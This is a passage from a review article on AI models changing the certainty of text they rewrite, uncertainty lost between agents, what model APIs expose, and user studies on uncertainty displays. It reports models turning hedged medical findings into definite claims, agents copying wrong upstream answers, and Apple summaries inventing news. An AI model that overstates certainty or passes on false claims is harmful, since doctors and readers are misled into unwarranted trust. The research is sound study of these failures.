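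The judge also finds some changes where none were intended. In a test on 100 pairs written to be equally certain, an earlier version reported a change in 13 and contradicted itself on 25. Some of these pairs may have differed slightly, but measured rates near 13% could still be mostly false alarms.

The texts were 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Five models paraphrased the findings or rewrote them as a *New York Times* journalist might. The models also paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for a patient.

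| Model | Changed, average of four tasks | Science, raised | Science, lowered | Medicine, raised | Medicine, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 19.0% | 21.9% | 14.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 37.5% | 24.2% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 42.9% | 24.8% | 15.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 33.5% | 33.1% | 12.3% | 19.9% |

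In both medicine and science, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised it more often than it lowered it only in medicine, where it did so three times as often. Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science, and mostly lowered it in medicine.

Most of the changes were small. In news rewriting, the models changed the certainty of 44% to 75% of the sentences, but the change was clear in only 4% to 16%. Among these clear changes, four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

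A hedged sentence has more room to become certain than a plain one, which could by itself tilt the results toward certainty. Belem and colleagues therefore compared the least certain quarter of the originals with the most certain quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it for only 20% to 50% of the most certain. The medical figures still depend on the choice of sentences, because ordinary reports consist mostly of plain observations and would give the models fewer hedges to remove.

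Larger models didn't reliably do better. In news rewriting, the share of changed sentences fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but on medical paraphrases the two were almost equal. GPT-5.4 changed slightly more news sentences than GPT-5.4 nano. The larger model lowered certainty in 31.0% and raised it in 15.1%, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### From "could be" to "are"

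In one of the X-ray reports, the radiologist noted that the space behind the breastbone looked larger than usual and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease among the possible causes. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the disease without considering the other diagnoses.

Uncertainty can also disappear over several rounds of paraphrasing. One sentence originally began "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around the lungs). After paraphrasing, the effusions "may be present", a hedge of about the same strength, but after further paraphrasing they "are present".

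In another original, an opacity, a pale area on the image, "could represent an early pneumonia". In a later version, infiltrates "are suggested by" the image, and eventually infiltration "is evidenced by" it, which sounds like proof. The model also replaced a description of the image with an interpretation, since an infiltrate is material in the lung itself.

A model can also replace a hedge with one of a different strength. A version for patients described an area "concerning for pneumonia" as "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Radiologists read such phrases so differently that some might accept this as a translation and others would call it an exaggeration.

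Belem and colleagues tested whether such changes accumulate by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The share of sentences whose certainty it had lowered hardly changed.

This growth is slower than a constant risk would produce. If each paraphrase had raised 20% of the sentences not yet affected, the total after five would have been

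1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%.

If no sentence reverts, a risk of only about 7% per step is enough to go from 20% to 40% in four more steps. The first paraphrase therefore did the most damage, but the later ones added to it.

In the science sentences, nearly all the change came with the first paraphrase, and the shares with raised and lowered certainty then leveled off. The medical sentences had about three times as many hedging expressions (4.84 per 100 words, compared with 1.54), partly because the X-ray sentences were selected for hedging. Belem and colleagues suggest that the extra hedging may have left more to weaken in later rounds.

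### What instructions can and can't fix

Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another, telling the models to keep the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of changed sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

Only the instruction about certainty made the models raise and lower certainty about equally often in paraphrases. Certainty still changed in two in five sentences, so this balance does little to protect a user who reads one rewritten finding. The researchers suggest generating several versions and rejecting those whose certainty differs from the source's, but they didn't test this.

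The choice of task matters at least as much. *The Slop Paradox* (Ansari, 2026) found that how much AI-rewritten radiology reports lost depended mainly on the type of rewriting, not the clinical content. The two larger studies differ on which task is worse. Du and colleagues found that patient versions lost more doubt than summaries. In Belem and colleagues' study, four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified for patients than when they paraphrased. But the simplification prompt, unlike the paraphrasing prompt, told the models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation, so the difference may come from the instructions rather than the intended reader.

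The studies seem even further apart on whole documents. When models paraphrased or simplified complete X-ray findings, the judge found changed certainty in only 2% to 5% of sentences, while Du and colleagues counted two in five terms as made definite. Much of this gap arises because the studies counted different things. Belem and colleagues counted every sentence, and most sentences in a report are plain observations that express no doubt. Du and colleagues counted only marked terms and favored documents with many levels of doubt. If their program searched the rewritten texts only for listed expressions, it also counted hedges reworded with unlisted expressions as lost, while the judge can accept them.

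The rate was higher for 500 academic abstracts, at 15% to 25% of claims, and the models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts on whole documents against independent human ratings.

### How people rewrite scientific findings

Journalists and press officers also exaggerate scientific findings, about 30% of them in earlier research that Belem and colleagues cite. That figure counts only exaggeration and comes from different methods, so it isn't directly comparable to the models' 30% to 49%, which includes changes in both directions.

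For a closer comparison, they applied their own judge to news sentences that people had written about the same 397 findings. The human versions differed from the original in certainty 23.9% of the time, compared with 44% to 75% for the models.

This probably overstates the models' disadvantage. The dataset pairs findings with news sentences, and the researchers kept only pairs that human raters had scored as close matches. This filter may have removed the journalists' worst distortions, while every rewrite by a model stayed in. The journalists also had other information about the research and had not been asked to restate one sentence. A fair test would give people and models the same findings and instructions.

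### Brevity, genre and training as causes

Shortening contributes to the loss of uncertainty but can't be the whole cause. Hedges are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them, and in a statistical analysis by Belem and colleagues, shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But news rewriting still raised certainty after they accounted for length, similarity of meaning and the model. Even when they looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of sentences, close to the overall rates of 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

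Compression doesn't always add words of certainty. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a small model summarize 74 long Japanese medical videos, and both tentative and certain words became rarer in the summaries. A second model mistook 32 of the 64 misleading videos for sound advice when it read the summaries, but only one when it read the full transcripts. Wake and colleagues suggest that compression made the videos seem more coherent and authoritative. The second model may also have been biased towards calling videos misleading when it read full transcripts, since it misjudged six of the ten sound videos that way.

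Genre affects wording. The original wording of one finding was that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make wounds regenerate. When asked to rewrite it as a news sentence, GPT-5.4 nano kept that phrase, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered". Models may have learned the more certain phrasing from science journalism. But they also changed the certainty of 38% to 64% of findings when asked only for a paraphrase, so journalistic habits aren't the only cause.

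The experiments gave little support to two other explanations. Random sampling isn't responsible, because greedy decoding increased the share of changed sentences by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more certainty. Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen the claims they agree with. They asked the models whether they believed each claim and found no meaningful relation between the answers and the change in certainty.

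Post-training remains a plausible cause because reward models are biased against hedges, but neither study can test this because neither included a base model for comparison. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed opposite tendencies when rewriting news, which suggests that post-training doesn't push every model in the same direction. Comparing paraphrases by the saved copies of Tülu 3 could show at which stage of training the added certainty appears.

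### When one agent's guess becomes another's input

A doctor who doubts a summary can look up the original report. Checking the original is harder when the summary goes to a program instead. Many systems divide work among several agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as search engines, and these agents pass results to one another.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that agent systems lose uncertainty because of the form in which agents pass on results. A search needs one query and a database field takes one value, so an agent that barely preferred its choice sends the same thing as an agent that was nearly certain of it.

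Suppose one agent has to find the year in which the invented bridge opened, and a second has to collect newspaper reports of the opening. The first agent gives 1912 a probability of 0.6 and 1913 a probability of 0.3. The search form has a single field for the year, so the first agent enters 1912. The second agent finds many articles from 1912 that mention the bridge, perhaps because builders were still working on it. It takes them as confirmation and writes its report. It has no reason to search 1913, because its task treats 1912 as settled.

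Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because a valid query or a neatly filled field makes a weak guess look reliable. The loss can grow with the number of steps. If three agents each choose correctly 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and the result is right only when all three choices are, then the result is right about 51% of the time (0.8³). The last agent's confidence reflects only its own step, so it might report 80%.

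They propose sending some of the first agent's internal activations, which they call latent uncertainty, along with its choice. A probe could reduce the activations to a risk score, or the second agent could receive them more directly as part of its input. They argue that the second agent can't determine from a single score whether to ask the user, search again or try another tool.

The evidence for this design is preliminary. The researchers sampled several answers to each question from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and used the disagreement among them as the measure of uncertainty. Activations predicted this disagreement better than the answer alone, a numerical score or a written description did. In another test, several models were less likely to accept earlier outputs when they received some signal of uncertainty. Neither result shows that a complete system with latent uncertainty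 would make fewer errors. The design also needs access to the models' internals, which most commercial services don't provide, and the two models have to be compatible.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related failure in pairs of agents. The first agent drafted an answer. The second received the draft and its own evidence, such as the relevant passages or a database description, and gave the final answer. The study used five benchmarks and five models as the second agent, and repeated each question without the draft.

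The second agents could solve 2,667 of the questions without a draft, but they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong with the draft. The worst case was Kimi K2.6 on a test of writing database queries, where the draft turned 24 of 75 correct answers (32%) into wrong ones. In 77 of 82 such reversals that the researchers examined, the second agent gave the draft's wrong answer, so it had copied the error rather than become confused.

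The paper's abstract presents 32% as the rate for wrong drafts, but the 75 questions include some with correct drafts, so the rate for wrong drafts alone must be higher. GPT-4o mini received a wrong draft for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. It answered 39 correctly and copied the error on 23 others that it could solve without a draft.

Drafts also helped with questions that the second agent couldn't solve, and when that agent had its own evidence, the gains and losses from drafts nearly cancelled out. Removing every draft is therefore not a solution. On questions where the draft was right, removing it lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

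Letting the second agent answer before it saw the draft didn't protect it from wrong drafts, and neither did telling it to prioritize the evidence. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Gong and colleagues read 60 chains of thought that ended in a copied error and found that the agents usually cited the right evidence but followed the draft anyway.

Hiding only the drafts that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged as suspicious worked better. The second agent answered those questions without seeing the draft. Accuracy on the database queries rose from 40.0% to 46.0%, and to 49.3% when a different model answered the flagged questions. On a benchmark where most drafts were right, nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms, and hiding those drafts lowered accuracy slightly.

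Gong and colleagues tested wrong answers but didn't compare drafts that said "1912" with drafts that said "probably 1912", so their experiments don't show how many errors a preserved hedge would have prevented. Two of their results suggest that a general expression of doubt would do little. Labeling the draft as unverified tool output instead of a teammate's answer made no detectable difference, and a general warning helped less than pointing out exactly where the error was. In practice the first agent can't locate its own error, but it could report the step where its confidence was lowest.

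## What the screen shows and what readers conclude

Readers can use only the signs of doubt that appear on the screen. Most products get their answers through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt and returns the answer along with whatever else the provider includes. If the provider leaves out a sign of doubt, products built on the API can't show it.

### Which providers return token probabilities

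OpenAI lists token probabilities among the optional outputs of its main API, but the option doesn't work while a model reasons. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove any request for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so as of November 2026 those two return no token probabilities.

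Developers don't get the probabilities of either the answer or the reasoning. Losing the answer's probability matters little, because after reasoning it is often a poor guide, but the probabilities of the reasoning are more useful.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for token probabilities and leaves that field of the response empty. Repeated sampling still works, but each sample needs its own request. For Claude 4.7 and later models, the interface also rejects any temperature below 1, which suits estimates of semantic confidence because a low temperature would inflate them.

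Google's practice is harder to establish. In the developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that these two models returned no token probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another developer posted an error message about the model not supporting token probabilities, from requests that had worked until that day. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that a newer Google interface lacks the setting for requesting them. These are users' reports about models older than Gemini 4, and Google may have changed its policy since.

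A company that wants to show confidence beside each answer from one of these reasoning models therefore has to ask the model to state its confidence as a number or pay for repeated samples.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

The chain of thought often contains doubts that the final answer omits, but the large providers don't return it in full. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, states that the API doesn't expose the raw reasoning and returns a summary only if the developer asks for one. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, the Japanese edition of a developer guide, states that Gemini returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries of its thoughts.

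Anthropic's *Thinking* gives the most detail. No setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Claude 5 and later models return an empty field by default, so developers receive only the answer unless they turn on a summary. A different model writes that summary, and the reasoning model never receives it, so it can't correct mistakes. Asking for the reasoning in the answer itself may not help, because several recent Claude models can refuse such requests.

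A second model now often summarizes the reasoning before readers see it, and models that rewrite text tend to add certainty. Anthropic states that its summaries keep the key ideas of the reasoning. But a doubt that the first model raised and then set aside may not count as a key idea, even though it would help a reader decide whether to check the answer.

Some doubt survives in the summaries. Pandey and colleagues found that the absence of hedges in Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries still predicted correct answers well. They couldn't compare the summaries with the full reasoning, so their result doesn't show how many doubts were lost. For closed models, only the companies have both texts. Outsiders could make the comparison on an open model by having another model summarize its reasoning and checking which doubts remain.

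### How people treat a plain statement

Most answers that users see are plain statements. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without asking them to express certainty, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or an emphatic phrase. They then tested how people interpret such answers.

Participants played a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin, who answered questions about national capitals. The researchers chose the hardest capitals from a trivia site so that people would have to judge Marvin's answers by the wording rather than by their own knowledge. In the basic version, 25 people each saw 106 questions with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…". For each question, they chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

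Readers relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on answers with plain openings just as often. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. They therefore treated the absence of any marker as a sign of certainty, so a model that leaves out its doubt appears confident to them.

Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with complete answers, and learned after each round whether they had decided well. Relying on Marvin earned 1 point if he was right and cost 1 point if he was wrong, while looking up the answer earned nothing. For an answer with a probability p of being right, relying on it therefore has an expected score of

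p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.5. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on him would have ended with zero points, the same as one who always looked things up. Only the wording could help.

For one group, Marvin always used emphatic phrases for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. For the other two groups, Marvin used the wrong kind of phrase five times in the first 20 rounds and was reliable for the remaining 30. The table shows how often people made the right decision.

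| Marvin's wording | First 20 rounds | Last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with emphatic phrases | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The group with appropriate wording throughout averaged 97% over all 50 rounds. After about 20 rounds, its members relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

In the early rounds, the people in the top row accepted 81% of the emphatic answers, though only 66% of those were right. Zhou and colleagues call them too reliant, but the scoring doesn't support this. At that accuracy, relying on an emphatic answer earned an average of 0.32 points, so a player with no other information should have accepted all of them. Judging by these figures, the first 20 rounds had about 15 emphatic answers, ten of them right, and five hedged answers, all wrong. Someone who always followed the wording would have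 decided correctly 75% of the time, almost exactly the participants' rate.

The later rounds are better evidence of harm, because following Marvin's wording in them would have given a score of 100%. People who had seen five overconfident errors still made the wrong choice in about four of the 30 rounds. The errors also affected how these people treated hedges, although Marvin had never misused hedges with them. They relied on 9% of the hedged answers, compared with 3% among people who hadn't seen the errors.

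The scoring may partly explain the asymmetry. Participants lost a point when they trusted a false answer but only missed out on one when they looked up a correct answer that was hedged, and people tend to remember losses more strongly. The study lasted 30 rounds, so it is unclear whether trust would have recovered after 100.

Other features of the game make people look more skilled than they probably are in daily life. The researchers removed the worst-performing 20% of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, but this may also have removed some who tried and misread the wording. Looking up an answer took no time or effort, so real users probably check hedged answers less than 90% of the time. All participants lived in the United States.

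Real models also gave less reliable signals than Marvin did at his worst. In the tests of nine models, which included prompts asking for certainty, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. Under the game's rules, relying on those emphatic answers would earn an average of 0.06 points. Newer models are more accurate, but readers who habitually accept plain answers don't automatically adjust to how accurate a model is.

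### What readers believe and what the model's confidence supports

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured how sure people are of a model's answers, which a choice between relying and checking doesn't show. They showed people models' answers with explanations, for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then compared these estimates with the model's own confidence.

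People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. The models' confidence was also a better guide to which answers were right than people's judgments were. Steyvers and colleagues call these differences the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. Both shrank when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the models' confidence, so ordinary sentences could have given readers some of the information they lacked.

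Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A model that adds three sentences of background to "It was 1912" may convince more readers of the date without giving them any evidence for it. An experiment on hedges should therefore keep answer length constant, because hedges add words, and the extra length may offset the doubt they express.

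### One score, scored steps or shaded words

A product can display uncertainty separately from the model's wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with an answer that showed no uncertainty. The 192 participants, 48 per condition, lived in the US and did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them right and four wrong. Participants could also open links or search the web before answering.

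One display showed the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer as a single bar. Another split the answer into a claim and the arguments for and against it, and showed them in a diagram, each with its own stated uncertainty. A third shaded individual words in red according to their token probabilities, and readers could hide the weaker shading with a slider.

| Display | Agreed with the model | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
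|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Scored arguments | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display made people more accurate, and the small differences in that column could be chance. Shading words made people agree with the model more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Compared with no uncertainty display, it raised agreement from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. The two increases are nearly equal, and half of the answers were wrong, so the gain and the loss cancelled out. (A table in the paper gives slightly different figures, in which agreement with wrong answers rose by 11 points.)

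The shading may have reassured people about everything that wasn't red. Some participants used it to decide what to check, while others found it distracting.

People checked outside sources less when they saw the diagram of arguments. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without an uncertainty display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The paper elsewhere gives link rates of only 12% and 20% for the same group, depending on whether the model was right, so the size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a check in itself. If so, a detailed display of the model's uncertainty can lead people to skip the outside evidence that would have exposed an error.

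The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the bar and the diagram used stated confidence, the shading used token probabilities, and all three looked completely different. The researchers defend this by arguing that products would differ in the same ways. They also left the confidence figures uncorrected, as a typical product might, so a better calibrated score could have helped more. Checking didn't guarantee success on questions this hard. One participant reported careful web searches and high confidence but got half of the answers right.

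### A disclaimer, highlighted words or a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured the benefits and harms of caution separately. They asked each of 400 people to answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and chose at random which to show.

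One group saw the advice alone. A second group also saw a sentence at the end reminding them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlighting on words with low token probabilities. The last group saw an argument that implied the answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The researchers measured reliance using only the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. Their main measure is the rate at which people followed good advice divided by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. The table shows the results for the logic questions.

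| Display | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting led people to reject more bad advice, but also more good advice. It mainly made them more suspicious, without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. The disclaimer was the only addition that improved both figures, and the only one that produced a statistically significant change in the ratio.

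This is thin evidence that the plainest display is the best. The result has a p-value of 0.04, and the paper tests this ratio twelve times across the two tasks. Even if none of the displays had any effect, an average of 0.6 of those tests would fall below 0.05. The disclaimer had no such effect on the ratio for the jars. Each person also saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

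None of the displays significantly changed final performance. On the logic questions, people were right 36.0% of the time alone and 46.1% with the model's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the model had it, so they lost more than half of the possible gain by misjudging when to rely on the model.

The displays also had costs:

- Highlighting made people take longer, and they rated the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.
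- Leaving out the answer took the most time. On the jars, people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their time on the original question, as those who saw it in full. Many ignored it instead. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%.
- The disclaimer added little reading time, though people rated the advice as less helpful.

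### Why a highlighted word may not mark a doubtful fact

One problem with highlighting is that token probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Bo and colleagues used strong red for tokens with a log-probability below −1 (a probability below 0.37) and pink for other tokens below −0.5 (0.61). Suppose a model answers the bridge question with "It first opened in 1912", with these invented probabilities.

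| Word | Probability | Log-probability | Colour | Likely alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "first" | 0.35 | −1.05 | Red | "opened", "officially" |
| "1912", answered directly | 0.60 | −0.51 | Pink | "1913", "1911" |
| "1912", after reasoning | 0.99 | −0.01 | None | Almost none |

The strongest warning is on a word the reader can safely ignore, while the year, which may be false, has a weaker warning or none. The bottom row has no warning because the model already fixed the year in its reasoning.

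Splitting a word into tokens can weaken the warning further. If the model writes "1912" as "191" with a probability of 0.99 and "2" with a probability of 0.6, the whole year has a probability of about 0.59, or an uncertainty of 41%. Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in a word, which gives √(0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.77, an uncertainty of only 23%. The reader would therefore see paler shading than a 41% uncertainty should produce.

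Bo and colleagues note that people need to understand this difference to use highlighting well, but they didn't tell participants how they had chosen the words. They removed highlighting from articles such as "the", which deals with the most obvious false alarms. A product could go further by sampling several answers, comparing their claims and marking only the claims that change. It would mark the year if other samples gave 1913, but it wouldn't mark "first". This method would still miss errors that every sample repeats.

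Some doubts are about more than a single word. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed uncertain in biographies and explanations written by Qwen3-8B. The readers marked dates and terms, but also whole sentences, paragraphs and relations between statements. One reader noticed that a text said an object was observed in 1054 and later said it was first detected in 1968. Each year could have a high token probability on its own, so word-level shading might mark neither.

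U-Lens groups the uncertain parts of a long answer, puts the most important ones first and suggests what the reader could do about each. In a test with 18 people, checking was more efficient and less tiring with U-Lens than with a display that showed only confidence. The sample is small, but the comparison addresses how a reader with limited time can decide what to check, a problem that colours and percentages leave unsolved.

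### Apple's news summaries

In late 2024, Apple put machine-written summaries of news alerts on iPhone lock screens. The feature combined several notifications from one app into a few short phrases, shown under the app's name with a small icon marking them as a summary. In December, the BBC complained to Apple about a summary, shown under the BBC News name, with the false news that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The same notification summarized two other BBC stories accurately.

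This was an invented claim, not a dropped hedge, but as with any plain statement, readers couldn't use the wording to tell the false phrase from the two true ones. The publisher's name also gave them an unwarranted reason to trust it. In January 2025, the BBC reported another false summary, which named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played.

Apple first responded in early January, when it told the BBC that an update would make clearer when a text was a summary by Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Later that month, with iOS 18.3, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps and put the remaining summaries in italics. It brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025 as an optional category, with a warning that summarizing may change the meaning of a headline.

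An icon, italics and a general warning show readers who wrote the text, but not which summary is wrong. Like the disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment, they look the same on true and false statements, but iPhone users see them far more than the experiment's four times. This error is easier to correct than uncertainty that never reaches the model's output, because readers can open the original story, but notifications are meant to let people learn the news without doing so.
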